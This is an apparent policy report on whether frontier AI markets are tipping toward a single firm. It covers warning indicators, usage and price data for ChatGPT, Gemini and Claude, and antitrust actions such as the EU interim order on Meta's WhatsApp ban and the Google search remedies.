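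### How many alarms would be right

False alarms weaken the historical signs and would affect these tests too. Suppose 20 of 100 suspect markets will tip, and a test detects 80 percent of those but also flags 30 percent of the rest. It would raise 16 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so only 40 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The test is more informative when it raises no alarm. Of the 60 markets it doesn't flag, only four tip, so the risk in an unflagged market falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

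These results depend on how common tipping is, which nobody knows for AI markets. If five of the 100 markets will tip, 12 percent of alarms are correct, compared with 73 percent if 50 will tip.

If a second test with the same accuracy also flags a market, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the chance of tipping rises from 40 to 64 percent. If both tests flag the market because of the same fact, such as customers' reluctance to switch, the chance stays close to 40 percent. This overlap is the main reason not to add up the Danish factors.

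An authority that wrongly concludes a market has tipped may also do too little. At a Harvard Kennedy School seminar, Nancy Rose and Jonathan Sallet asked whether authorities have put too little effort into promoting direct competition with large technology companies because they assume tipped markets are invulnerable to it. Giving up on such efforts protects the leader unless the market has permanently tipped, in which case they would be wasted.

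### What to watch, in order of usefulness

Signs rank higher in the list below if they could appear early and have few explanations other than tipping. The ranking is a judgement based on the theory and the historical cases, since nobody has measured how often each sign correctly predicts tipping. The percentages are illustrations rather than established thresholds.

| Rank | Indicator | Cause for concern | Reassuring |
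|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How new customers respond to a better or cheaper rival | Most still choose the leader after the rival has been clearly better for months | Many choose the rival within weeks |
| 2 | The leader's share of new customers compared with its share of all customers | Higher and rising, such as 70% against 55% | Lower, such as 40% against 55% |
| 3 | Which models outside developers support | New tools work with the leader's model first, or only with that model | Most new tools work with several models from the start |
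| 4 | Exclusive contracts and default placement | The leader's deals cover more new customers each year and are hard to end | Deals are short, and rivals win some of them |
| 5 | Cost of winning a new customer | The leader's cost falls sharply while its rivals' costs don't | The leader has to spend about as much as its rivals |
| 6 | Use of rivals by the leader's own customers | Fewer use a rival, or they use it only for trials | Many give rivals a substantial part of their work |
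| 7 | Recovery from temporary shocks | New customers' choices take longer to return to normal each time | Recovery stays quick while market shares are fairly even |
| 8 | Price increases or worse terms | Customers stay although rivals offer a better deal | Customers leave |
| 9 | Total market share | One firm stays above 80% through several generations of products | The lead changes hands |

The top indicator comes closest to the definition of tipping because it shows whether a rival can still win by offering something better. Frequent releases make recovery from shocks hard to measure, but they help with this test, because each time a rival releases a better model, an authority can check again whether new customers choose it.

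Deciding which model is better is hard because benchmark scores may not reflect what customers need. An authority could ask customers to compare answers without knowing which model produced them. It would also need to distinguish customers who are loyal to the leader from those who know little about the rival.

Price increases and total market share rank last because they usually came late in the historical cases. The top two indicators both depend on what new customers choose, so an authority shouldn't treat them as separate warnings. Outside developers' decisions are a better second source of evidence, especially if developers have begun to favour one model before its lead appears in the sales figures.

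## How concentrated frontier AI is in late 2026

The market for consumer AI assistants has become less concentrated since early 2025, because Google and Anthropic have taken share from OpenAI. Smaller developers have also lost share over the same period, so the three companies' combined share has grown. The leader has changed more often in the markets for coding tools and rented models, but the public figures for those markets are much poorer.

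### Who uses the assistants

In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 percent of the world's AI agents sector in May. The authority took the figure from a French news report on data from Sensor Tower, which counts how many people use each assistant's app or website. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives the shares as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. The 84 percent is therefore a share of users. Revenue may be divided very differently, and the figure doesn't cover the models that companies pay to use through an API.

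The shares also count some people more than once. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. These counts are in the same proportion as the shares, so Sensor Tower seems to have divided each assistant's users by the sum of every assistant's users, about 2.4 billion. If that total represents 1.6 billion people, many of whom use two assistants, ChatGPT reaches 69 percent of them, although its share is only 46 percent. ChatGPT's share also falls when one of its users starts using Gemini as well, even if ChatGPT loses no users.

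EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports that, by this measure, ChatGPT's share declined steadily from September 2025 and first dropped below half in March 2026. Google's count of Gemini's monthly users rose from 400 million in May 2025 to more than 900 million in May 2026. Sensor Tower's figure for that month was 662 million, and nobody outside the two companies can fully explain the difference.

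### A falling index and a steady top three

Data on web visits go back further. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, uses Similarweb's estimates of visits to the seven largest general chatbots. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the market shares it reports.

| Share of web visits | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
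|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot | 4.5% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Largest three together | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Concentration index | 6,040 | 6,350 | 5,580 | 3,840 | 3,970 |

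The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under American merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Between May 2025 and October 2026, the index fell by more than a third, from 6,350 to 3,970. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, and that number rose from 1.6 to 2.5.

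The combined share of the largest three hardly changed, at about 93 percent on both dates, but the same total can hide very different levels of concentration. If three firms had 31 percent each, the index would be about 2,900, and a dissatisfied customer would have two other large suppliers. If one firm had 85 percent and the other two had 4 percent each, the index would be about 7,260, and the leader would face little competition. An authority that watched only the top three's total would miss a leader pulling away, or one losing share, as ChatGPT did in the year to April 2026.

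Anthropic's Claude overtook DeepSeek for third place in 2026. The combined share of visits going to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rose from 83.5 percent in February 2025 to 93 percent in October 2026, so the combined share of the other four assistants fell by more than half. This is consistent with a market settling into an oligopoly.

ChatGPT's decline on this measure has also stopped. Over the year to October 2026, combined monthly visits to the seven sites grew by about 2.25 billion, while ChatGPT's fell slightly. But from May to October, ChatGPT gained 483 million monthly visits and Claude gained 301 million, while visits to every other assistant fell. ChatGPT accounted for 62 percent of the two assistants' combined gains, more than its 54 percent share of all visits in May.

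The second most useful warning sign in the earlier ranking was a leader whose share of new customers exceeds its share of all customers. The evidence on this sign is weak, because visits aren't customers and ChatGPT's traffic usually rises at the start of autumn. In October alone, Claude gained nearly twice as many visits as ChatGPT.

### Why another count shows a dominant leader

The measure can decide whether the market looks open:

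| What is counted | Source | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, apps and web | Sensor Tower | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, seven chatbots | Momentic | Oct 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Sessions, apps and web, six chatbots | EconoTimes | Sept 2026 | over 81% | – | – |

The last row uses an estimate by Graphite, a marketing firm, reported by EconoTimes, that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in one month. Squaring ChatGPT's share alone gives an index above 6,500. Measured by sessions, the market was therefore as concentrated in September 2026 as it had been in May 2025 measured by web visits.

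Most of the gap probably comes from how often people open each app. If someone uses ChatGPT five times a day and Gemini once a week, Sensor Tower counts one user of each, while Graphite counts about 150 ChatGPT sessions and four Gemini sessions a month. Graphite estimates that 83 percent of ChatGPT's use is in apps, which web visit counts exclude entirely. It had earlier estimated that all other models together accounted for 11 percent of global use. If Graphite's two estimates of global use are comparable, ChatGPT has lost ground by this measure too, but much less.

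The better count depends on what is being assessed. Sessions matter more for usage data and advertising, because a developer learns little from a user who visits once a month. User counts show how many people have tried a rival, and a lack of such experience kept Google users from discovering Bing. Time spent falls somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that in November 2025 ChatGPT app users spent 17 minutes a day in it, compared with 11 for Gemini's users, whose time had more than doubled since March.

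Market shares look different when only apps are counted. Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026. Grok's rose from 1.6 to 15.2 percent, though it had only 3.5 percent of web visits in January 2026. A fourth series, from the web-analytics company Statcounter, showed ChatGPT falling from 80 to 52 percent between September and October 2026. Momentic thinks Statcounter is measuring how often assistants send people to other websites. A competition authority that relied on this series would have seen a steep drop that no other count confirms.

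Shares also differ widely between countries. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 68 percent of web visits in the United Kingdom but only 47 percent in Vietnam, where Gemini had 44 percent. In Italy, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT. In China, DeepSeek led the seven assistants that Momentic covers, which exclude larger domestic ones such as Doubao.

### Coding and rented models

The best-known figures for coding date from mid-2025, when the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put Claude's share of the code generation market at 42 percent and OpenAI's at 21 percent. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites them as evidence that OpenAI's dominance has eroded. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Claude Code's revenue supports the general picture, since it reached an annual rate of $1 billion within about six months.

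For rented models, OpenRouter's records are more recent but cover perhaps 1 percent of the world's use. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses the same index to calculate the effective number of developers from each one's share of tokens. By August 2026, that number had grown to 2.7 times its January 2025 level. An increase of this size would lower an index of 5,000 to about 1,850. Customers of a routing service switch unusually easily, so concentration has probably fallen less in the rest of the market.

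In 2023 OpenAI led in all of these segments. It has since lost first place to Anthropic in coding and, narrowly, among American businesses. On OpenRouter, three developers each led at some point in 2025. OpenAI has stayed first among consumer assistants throughout. The difference fits Hagiu and Wright's point that a newcomer can't undercut a free product.

Even paying customers don't always choose the better offer. Küsters and Kullas cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models accounted for 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that these choices cost users $24.8 billion in 2025.

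This is direct evidence on the top-ranked indicator, how customers respond to a better or cheaper rival, and it suggests that they are slow to switch. But several competing developers make the closed models, so the finding is about a barrier around the leading group, not any one firm's position. Test scores may also miss what customers pay for, such as reliability or legal guarantees.

### The gap in quality

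Raman and colleagues also used LM Arena to measure the gaps between models. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and the site turns these choices into chess-style ratings. A 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64 percent of the time, and a 200-point lead means they prefer it about 76 percent of the time.

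Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, its lead over the twentieth by 61 percent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 percent. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4 times, which suggests that the gaps did not shrink only because a few developers released many similar models.

To explain the crowding, the study uses a theoretical model in which developers divide their spending among skills such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons as possible. If improvements cost more as a model gets better, and developers that lag behind still have cheap improvements left to make, the gaps close. The records fit this pattern. When a developer was 10 points further behind in one skill than in another, its next releases gained about 4.8 points more in the weaker skill. Developers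 still have some lasting strengths, so the models haven't become interchangeable.

Raman and colleagues say they haven't shown why the gaps closed. Their explanation assumes diminishing returns, and that assumption would fail if a developer's own AI sped up its research enough to widen a lead. The Arena covers only models that developers choose to submit, so it can't show how far ahead an unreleased model may be.

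The ratings could also understate differences between the best models if people's everyday questions are too easy to reveal them. Models with similar Arena ratings could still differ widely on week-long programming jobs, which are the jobs businesses pay the most for.

Published test scores used to help compare models on harder tasks. In mid-2026, the top two models were practically level on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6. But according to Momentic, none of the main models released in September and October came with a score on this test, and developers now advertise results on different ones. Outsiders can no longer compare all the newest models on a common published scale.

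### Prices and terms

Most list prices for the developers' main models fell from May to October 2026. The table gives Momentic's figures for a million output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

| Developer | May 2026 | October 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 | $10 | The October model is mid-range; the top one costs $50 |
| Anthropic | $25 | $20 | Anthropic also sells the more capable Fable models |
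| Google | $12 | $10 | Introductory offer; the standard price is $20 |
| xAI | $6 | $6 | – |
| DeepSeek | $3.48 | $3.48 | – |

OpenAI's price for its most capable model rose from $30 to $50, and Google's will rise above its May level once the offer ends. Competition is easier to see among the cheapest models, where OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 50 cents for their smallest.

A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. The Autorité cites a study by the consultancy EY in which an answer cost about 4 cents in 2023 and a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026. The customer gets much more for the money, but a company that budgets by the job may feel that AI has become more expensive.

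Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed their terms. Anthropic moved its business subscribers to usage-based pricing in April 2026 and still overtook OpenAI among American businesses by May. In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription in the United States. ChatGPT's American web visits were still 14 percent higher in October than a year earlier.

These cases are weak evidence of lock-in, because heavier use costs suppliers more and a month is too short for many companies to switch suppliers. People who dislike advertisements can also switch to Claude, which Anthropic has said it will keep ad-free.

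### Entry, exit and money

The clearest new entrants since 2023 are xAI and DeepSeek, and neither has kept growing among consumers. Web visits to xAI's Grok fell 27 percent in the six months to October 2026. DeepSeek's share has stayed near 4 percent since it first drew wide attention in early 2025. Web visits to Perplexity, which relies largely on other companies' models, fell 60 percent in a year, although more than half of its American users are on its app.

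Microsoft's position is harder to judge. Küsters and Kullas report that the FTC has been examining whether the company scaled back its own AI research after partnering with OpenAI, which would be an example of a rival cutting investment. But Copilot now uses Microsoft's own models as well as OpenAI's. Copilot's small share of web visits is a poor measure of its use, because most of that use takes place inside Windows and Office.

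Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 is the best evidence of what staying at the frontier costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, enough to cover about a sixth of those commitments. In the first half of the year, its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that revenue now exceeds computing costs.

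Anthropic has committed to billions in compute, but its customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would squeeze its profits (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This appears to be good evidence that contracts don't lock customers in, though a company that has spent a year adapting its software to Claude may still find it hard to leave. Companies selling shares also have legal reasons to describe every risk, so the filing may overstate this one.

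The commitments can also strengthen Anthropic against smaller rivals. Chips and electricity are scarce, and newcomers can't rent the capacity that Anthropic has reserved. The Danish authority named early access to scarce chips as a development to watch. A developer without tens of billions of dollars probably can't get comparable terms from a cloud company.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and in such a downturn a developer's own income starts to matter more than its investors' willingness to wait for returns. Anthropic had already raised its money, but OpenAI, whose listing Parekh expects in 2027, may have to sell shares to more sceptical buyers. Smaller developers have less to show those buyers. The filing is not enough to determine which developers would survive a long shortage of funding. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz reports that the company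 thinks it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research.

### Different readings of the same market

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic reading. It compares generative AI with search and social media to see whether the same three causes of dominance are present. It finds that users rarely interact with one another through AI tools, that developers struggle to turn complicated conversations into automatic improvements, and that models aren't free, so entrants can compete on price. In its May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, most of those whose companies used generative AI had several suppliers (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*).

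The argument about prices holds for businesses but not for most consumers. Anthropic has the highest share of paying users of any assistant, at only 13 percent, according to Sensor Tower. Everyone else pays nothing, as in search. But a free answer costs the supplier more than a free search because it uses expensive computing power, so a leader with a billion users can't serve them all generously without other income.

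The survey has the same limit as the Azure data, because a company with four suppliers may send nearly all its work to one. Asoni and colleagues say it is uncertain whether competition will last, and that the old causes of dominance could return if developers build AI into platforms that collect a lot of user data. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by letting companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer their services inside ChatGPT.

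The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority looked at much the same facts in the same spring and was less reassured. It agreed that people could easily use several assistants, but expected this to become less attractive as advanced versions cost more and assistants learned their users' preferences. It thought businesses that build a model into their software had a more direct reason to stay with that model. It also thought network effects could appear quickly if many programmers built compatible tools around the same open model. The authority called its assessment preliminary. Data from the following 18 months have so far supported *Contested Ground* on the leader's share and the Danish authority on the difficulties of smaller firms.

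In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas of the German think tank cep described foundation models as a "winner-takes-most" market. In January 2026 they wrote that competition among models had become much stronger than they had expected, but might prove fragile because the next generation would need so much money and electricity. They now worry more about chips, where they put Nvidia's share at 80 to 92 percent, and about assistants built into products people already use. One of their supporting claims is doubtful. They cite Similarweb data as showing that Gemini was more popular than ChatGPT for chatting, but Similarweb estimated nearly three times as many web visits for ChatGPT in January 2026.

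The interests behind the three documents differ. *Contested Ground* lists no funder in its disclosures, but three of its four authors work at the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases about AI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research. The Danish authority is a public body that enforces competition law, which may incline it to take risks seriously. The foundation Stiftung Ordnungspolitik runs cep.

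### What outsiders can't see

Even the best public figures leave gaps in most of the indicators. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (OECD.AI, 2026) warns that web traffic excludes models that companies build into their own products. It also reports that people who visit smaller chatbot sites almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude too. The smaller sites therefore have few exclusive users, but the finding doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users would switch to a better rival.

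| Indicator | What the public can see | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a better or cheaper rival | Web visits after each release | Developers, from sign-ups and cancellations |
| Leader's share of new customers | Changes in total visits | Developers; Apple and Google, from their app stores |
| Which models outside tools support | Public code and announcements | Software companies with private code |
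| Exclusive and default deals | Press releases and court papers | Developers, phone makers and cloud companies |
| Cost of winning a customer | Company-wide totals in stock-market filings | Developers |
| Use of rivals by the leader's customers | Surveys and OpenRouter's records | Cloud companies, each for its own customers |
| Recovery from shocks | Monthly estimates | Developers, from daily logs |
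| Prices and terms | List prices | Developers and large customers, from private contracts |
| Total share | Estimates of users and visits | Developers, from revenue by product |

The two top-ranked indicators are among the hardest to interpret. Claude's visits rose 24 percent in October 2026 after Anthropic released three new models, while ChatGPT's rose only 2 percent after OpenAI released one. Customers seem to be responding to quality, but the figures don't distinguish new users from existing ones who came back more often. Anthropic could quickly tell them apart using its sign-up records, but it would also need OpenAI's records to learn whether those people had left ChatGPT.

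## Antitrust cases and merger review before dominance

A competition authority can demand sign-up records and private contracts that outsiders can't see. But it can act on them only if it has legal grounds, and the main antitrust laws apply to firms that already have great market power or are close to getting it.

### Laws that wait for a winner

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans only firms that are already dominant from abusing their position, so a firm that isn't yet dominant can shut rivals out of its own product without breaching the article. EU courts presume dominance when a firm has held at least half of a market for some time, and the European Commission seldom finds dominance at market shares below 40 percent.

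For OpenAI, the outcome could depend on what the Commission chooses to count, because estimates of ChatGPT's share range from 46 percent of users to over 81 percent of sessions. A real case would use European figures, but the outcome could still depend on this choice.

Article 102 also covers several firms that are dominant together. To apply this to the three market leaders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the Commission would have to show that they behave almost like a single firm, for example because each avoids price cuts that it expects the others to match. That is hard to argue while they keep taking customers from one another.

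American law can reach a firm earlier, because the Sherman Act prohibits attempts to monopolize as well as monopolization. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. The lower courts had inferred that probability from the defendants' unfair conduct, but the Supreme Court required proof of their power in a properly defined market.

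Market share therefore also matters in claims of attempted monopolization. In 1992, a federal appeals court suggested as a rule of thumb that these claims should normally fail if the firm has less than 30 percent of the market, should usually fail between 30 and 50 percent, and can succeed above 50 percent. Under this rule, a claim that Anthropic was trying to monopolize consumer assistants would almost certainly fail, because Claude has about 12 percent of web visits.

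Even a large market share may not be enough to prove attempted monopolization. The trial court in the Microsoft case found that the company had attempted to monopolize browsers. Internet Explorer had at least 80 percent of browser use by 2001, but an appeals court reversed the finding that year because the government had not properly defined a browser market or shown that barriers to entry protected it.

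### Power in one market, harm in another

An authority can sometimes avoid this problem if the firm is already dominant in another market. Under EU law, the dominance and the harm can be in different markets. The Commission can therefore show that Meta dominates messaging and is using WhatsApp to keep rival AI assistants away from users, without having to show that Meta leads in AI assistants.

American courts apply a stricter test. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that using a monopoly in one market to gain ground in a second breaks the law only if the firm is dangerously likely to monopolize the second market. But a monopolist may not exclude a new technology to protect the monopoly it already has. The government won this part of the Microsoft case on appeal. The Navigator browser threatened Windows because developers might one day have written programs for Navigator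 instead, and the government didn't have to prove that they would have. A similar case could allege that Google was excluding AI assistants to protect its search business.

Either approach works against companies with a monopoly that predates AI assistants, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta. They would not help much if the assistant market tipped to OpenAI through its own growth, because OpenAI has no older monopoly to abuse.

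### The ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

The Meta case is the main test of this approach in AI. Meta built an interface through which companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users, and opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. According to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), the Spanish assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users.

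Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. On 15 October it banned rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. A restaurant, for example, could still use a chatbot to take orders. OpenAI told its WhatsApp users to move to the ChatGPT app and said that more than 50 million people had used the service on WhatsApp, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

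The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December and warned Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. At that price, sending a user ten answers a day would cost an assistant's developer roughly €15 to €40 a month. Since most people pay nothing for their assistant, the Commission regarded the fee as equivalent to a ban.

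### The order of June 2026

To impose interim measures, the Commission must show an infringement "at first sight", which takes less proof than a final decision. It must also show an urgent need to act because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission decided that the case met both conditions. It gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that had applied before 15 October. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of Meta's average daily revenue for each day of delay. The maximum would be about €21 million a day, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of €152 billion.

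The European Commission treated the case as urgent because it found that Meta's policy threatened competition while the market was still open to challengers. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) warned that the market could have tipped before the investigation was over. The Commission did not have to prove that the market would tip. According to the law firm Steptoe, an earlier order against the chipmaker Broadcom had also established that interim measures can address harm that builds up gradually, which is how markets usually tip.

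The Broadcom order was the only other one under the current rules. It came in 2019, though the Commission's press release on Meta dates it to 2009. In 2001, the Commission had ordered the data company IMS Health to license the structure of its pharmaceutical data. A court suspended that order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests this defeat helps explain why the Commission then didn't use the power for nearly two decades.

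### Whether rivals must need WhatsApp

The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. The most disputed part is how badly rivals must need access before a dominant firm has to grant it. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said a refusal is abusive only if, among other things, the facility is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

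Access to WhatsApp is probably not indispensable for ChatGPT, which reaches most of its users without it. The Commission relied instead on a February 2025 ruling against Google, which had kept an app for finding car chargers off Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The Court held that if a firm has built a platform for others to use, access doesn't have to be indispensable. Rivals need only show that exclusion could harm competition and has no objective justification.

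Schrepel found that, of 676 Commission decisions, only the Meta decision cites the Android Auto ruling. A history of supplying rivals was one fact for the Commission to weigh in earlier cases, but in the Meta case it helped determine which test applied. Steptoe expected the final decision to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp, but the Commission wrote in the published text that "access does not need to be indispensable". If the EU courts rule that it does, the Commission could lose even if its account of the market is right.

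### Meta's objections

Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that their traffic strained its systems, and that its fee had restored real access. The European Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta's argument that rival assistants strain WhatsApp's systems looks weakest. The Italian competition authority, which examined it first, found that Meta had offered no proof. Rival assistants accounted for less than 1 percent of WhatsApp's daily messages, and Meta AI was still using the same systems. Message counts are a crude measure of strain, since generating or sending an image takes more capacity than sending a line of text, but OpenAI had also offered to share the costs.

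Meta has a better argument about price. It said the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of European businesses that pay (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta had made replies to users free in 2024. Still, Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero, and the decision doesn't say what fee would be lawful. A compromise may be possible, since the developer of Poke, an assistant that works inside messaging apps, said it would accept "reasonable" charges and would rather pay per user than per message (Ferrari and Crofts, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*, 2026).

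The order could also discourage firms from opening their products. The decision holds that a dominant firm that chose to open its platform can't later argue that access weakens its incentive to invest. A company that expects to become dominant may decide it is safer never to let rivals in, because the stricter *Bronner* test would then protect it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. OpenAI faces a similar choice when it decides which outside services to allow inside ChatGPT.

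The order also helps OpenAI, which already leads in assistants. It is hard to judge how close Meta was to threatening that lead, because Meta AI receives more than half of its requests through WhatsApp, and public counts of app and website use miss them.

### Italy acted first

The Italian Competition Authority began investigating Meta in July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and added the ban to its case in November. It announced on 24 December that it had ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued (*A576*, 2025).

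| | Italian authority | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening the case on the ban to the order | 27 days | 187 days |
| Where the order applies | Italy | European Economic Area |
| What Meta had to do | Suspend the ban | Restore free access on the old terms |

The Italian order left Meta more freedom over prices. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban, but in February 2026 it introduced a per-message fee in Italy. The Commission removed that freedom by restoring the old price along with access.

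In its full decision, the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2025) explained how the ban might lock users in. It argued that a large user base improves an assistant's reputation, lets users share their experiences and supplies training data. It also argued that, under the ban, only Meta would learn from conversations in WhatsApp, and that its increasingly personalised answers would make users reluctant to leave.

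AGCM didn't measure any of these effects. For the network effects, it cited statements by OpenAI, The Interaction Company (which makes Poke) and Luzia's developer, all of which wanted Meta to lift the ban. The Danish authority had seen no strong sign of direct network effects among chatbots, and the evidence from search suggests that extra data help a small firm much more than an established one. A final decision should be based on measurements, though a plausible account may be enough for a temporary order.

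AGCM had better evidence that newcomers need WhatsApp to find users. Luzia started on messaging apps and launched its own app only after attracting users there. Poke works only inside messaging apps. OpenAI said WhatsApp helped it reach people with less technical experience or poorer internet access. Losing WhatsApp could therefore hurt a small assistant even if usage data made no difference to its quality.

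### What has happened since the order

Some rivals have returned to WhatsApp. Poke's developer announced its return within two days of the Commission's order. ChatGPT came back on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. It had been away for almost six months, a long time in a market where developers release new models every few months.

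Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, which lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. To judge whether the order works, the Commission would need to know how many people first try an assistant on WhatsApp and keep using it; the number of assistants available there is a poor measure of this.

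### What the Google ruling means for AI

The most important US order for AI assistants came from the search case against Google. Judge Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, decided on remedies on 2 September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, but refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement.

Google can no longer require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get the Play app store, or tie its payments for Search to where they place Gemini. It also can't stop partners from offering rival assistants. In December 2025, Judge Mehta also limited default contracts to one year.

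The order covers Gemini even though Mehta had not found a monopoly in AI assistants. He wanted to stop Google from repeating in AI what it had done in search, so this part of the ruling tries to prevent a market from tipping before anyone dominates it. But the ruling came almost five years after the case was filed, and it depended on proof that Google already had a monopoly in search.

Google can still pay for placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive. In January 2025, it began paying Samsung to install Gemini on Samsung phones. OpenAI can bid for the same placement every year, but Google has far more advertising revenue to bid with. A phone maker may also install both companies' assistants but give Google's the more prominent position.

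Google must also share part of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results for a limited time. AI developers can qualify if they plan to compete in search. OpenAI told the court that Google had refused its 2024 request for access to search results. Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggest that click data would help Bing very little, but an AI assistant may benefit more from the index and the results, which it needs to look up current facts.

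Mehta based much of his decision on the rise of generative AI, which he wrote had "changed the course of this case". During the first trial, in 2023, no witness had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the 2025 remedies hearing it was a central subject. He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades, so he was more cautious about breaking Google up or banning its payments. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, partly because of generative AI.

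His prediction was sensible, but new competition in AI may not weaken Google. Gemini's growth has made the assistant market less concentrated, but it also means that some people who leave Google's search engine for an assistant are moving to another Google product.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause its duties to share data and search results. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

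### Purchases that are too small to review

Authorities can block an acquisition that would significantly reduce competition later, even if no company is dominant yet, so merger review is potentially the earliest of these tools. But companies only have to notify authorities of deals above certain thresholds.

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover in the EU. Turnover measures past sales, but the price of a young company mostly reflects what buyers expect it to earn. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. The United States looks mainly at the value of the deal, and Germany and Austria have added tests based on deal value.

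National authorities can also refer a deal to the Commission. In September 2024 the Court of Justice limited this route by ruling that a country can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Some countries, including Italy, have since relied on laws that let them "call in" smaller deals that seem risky.

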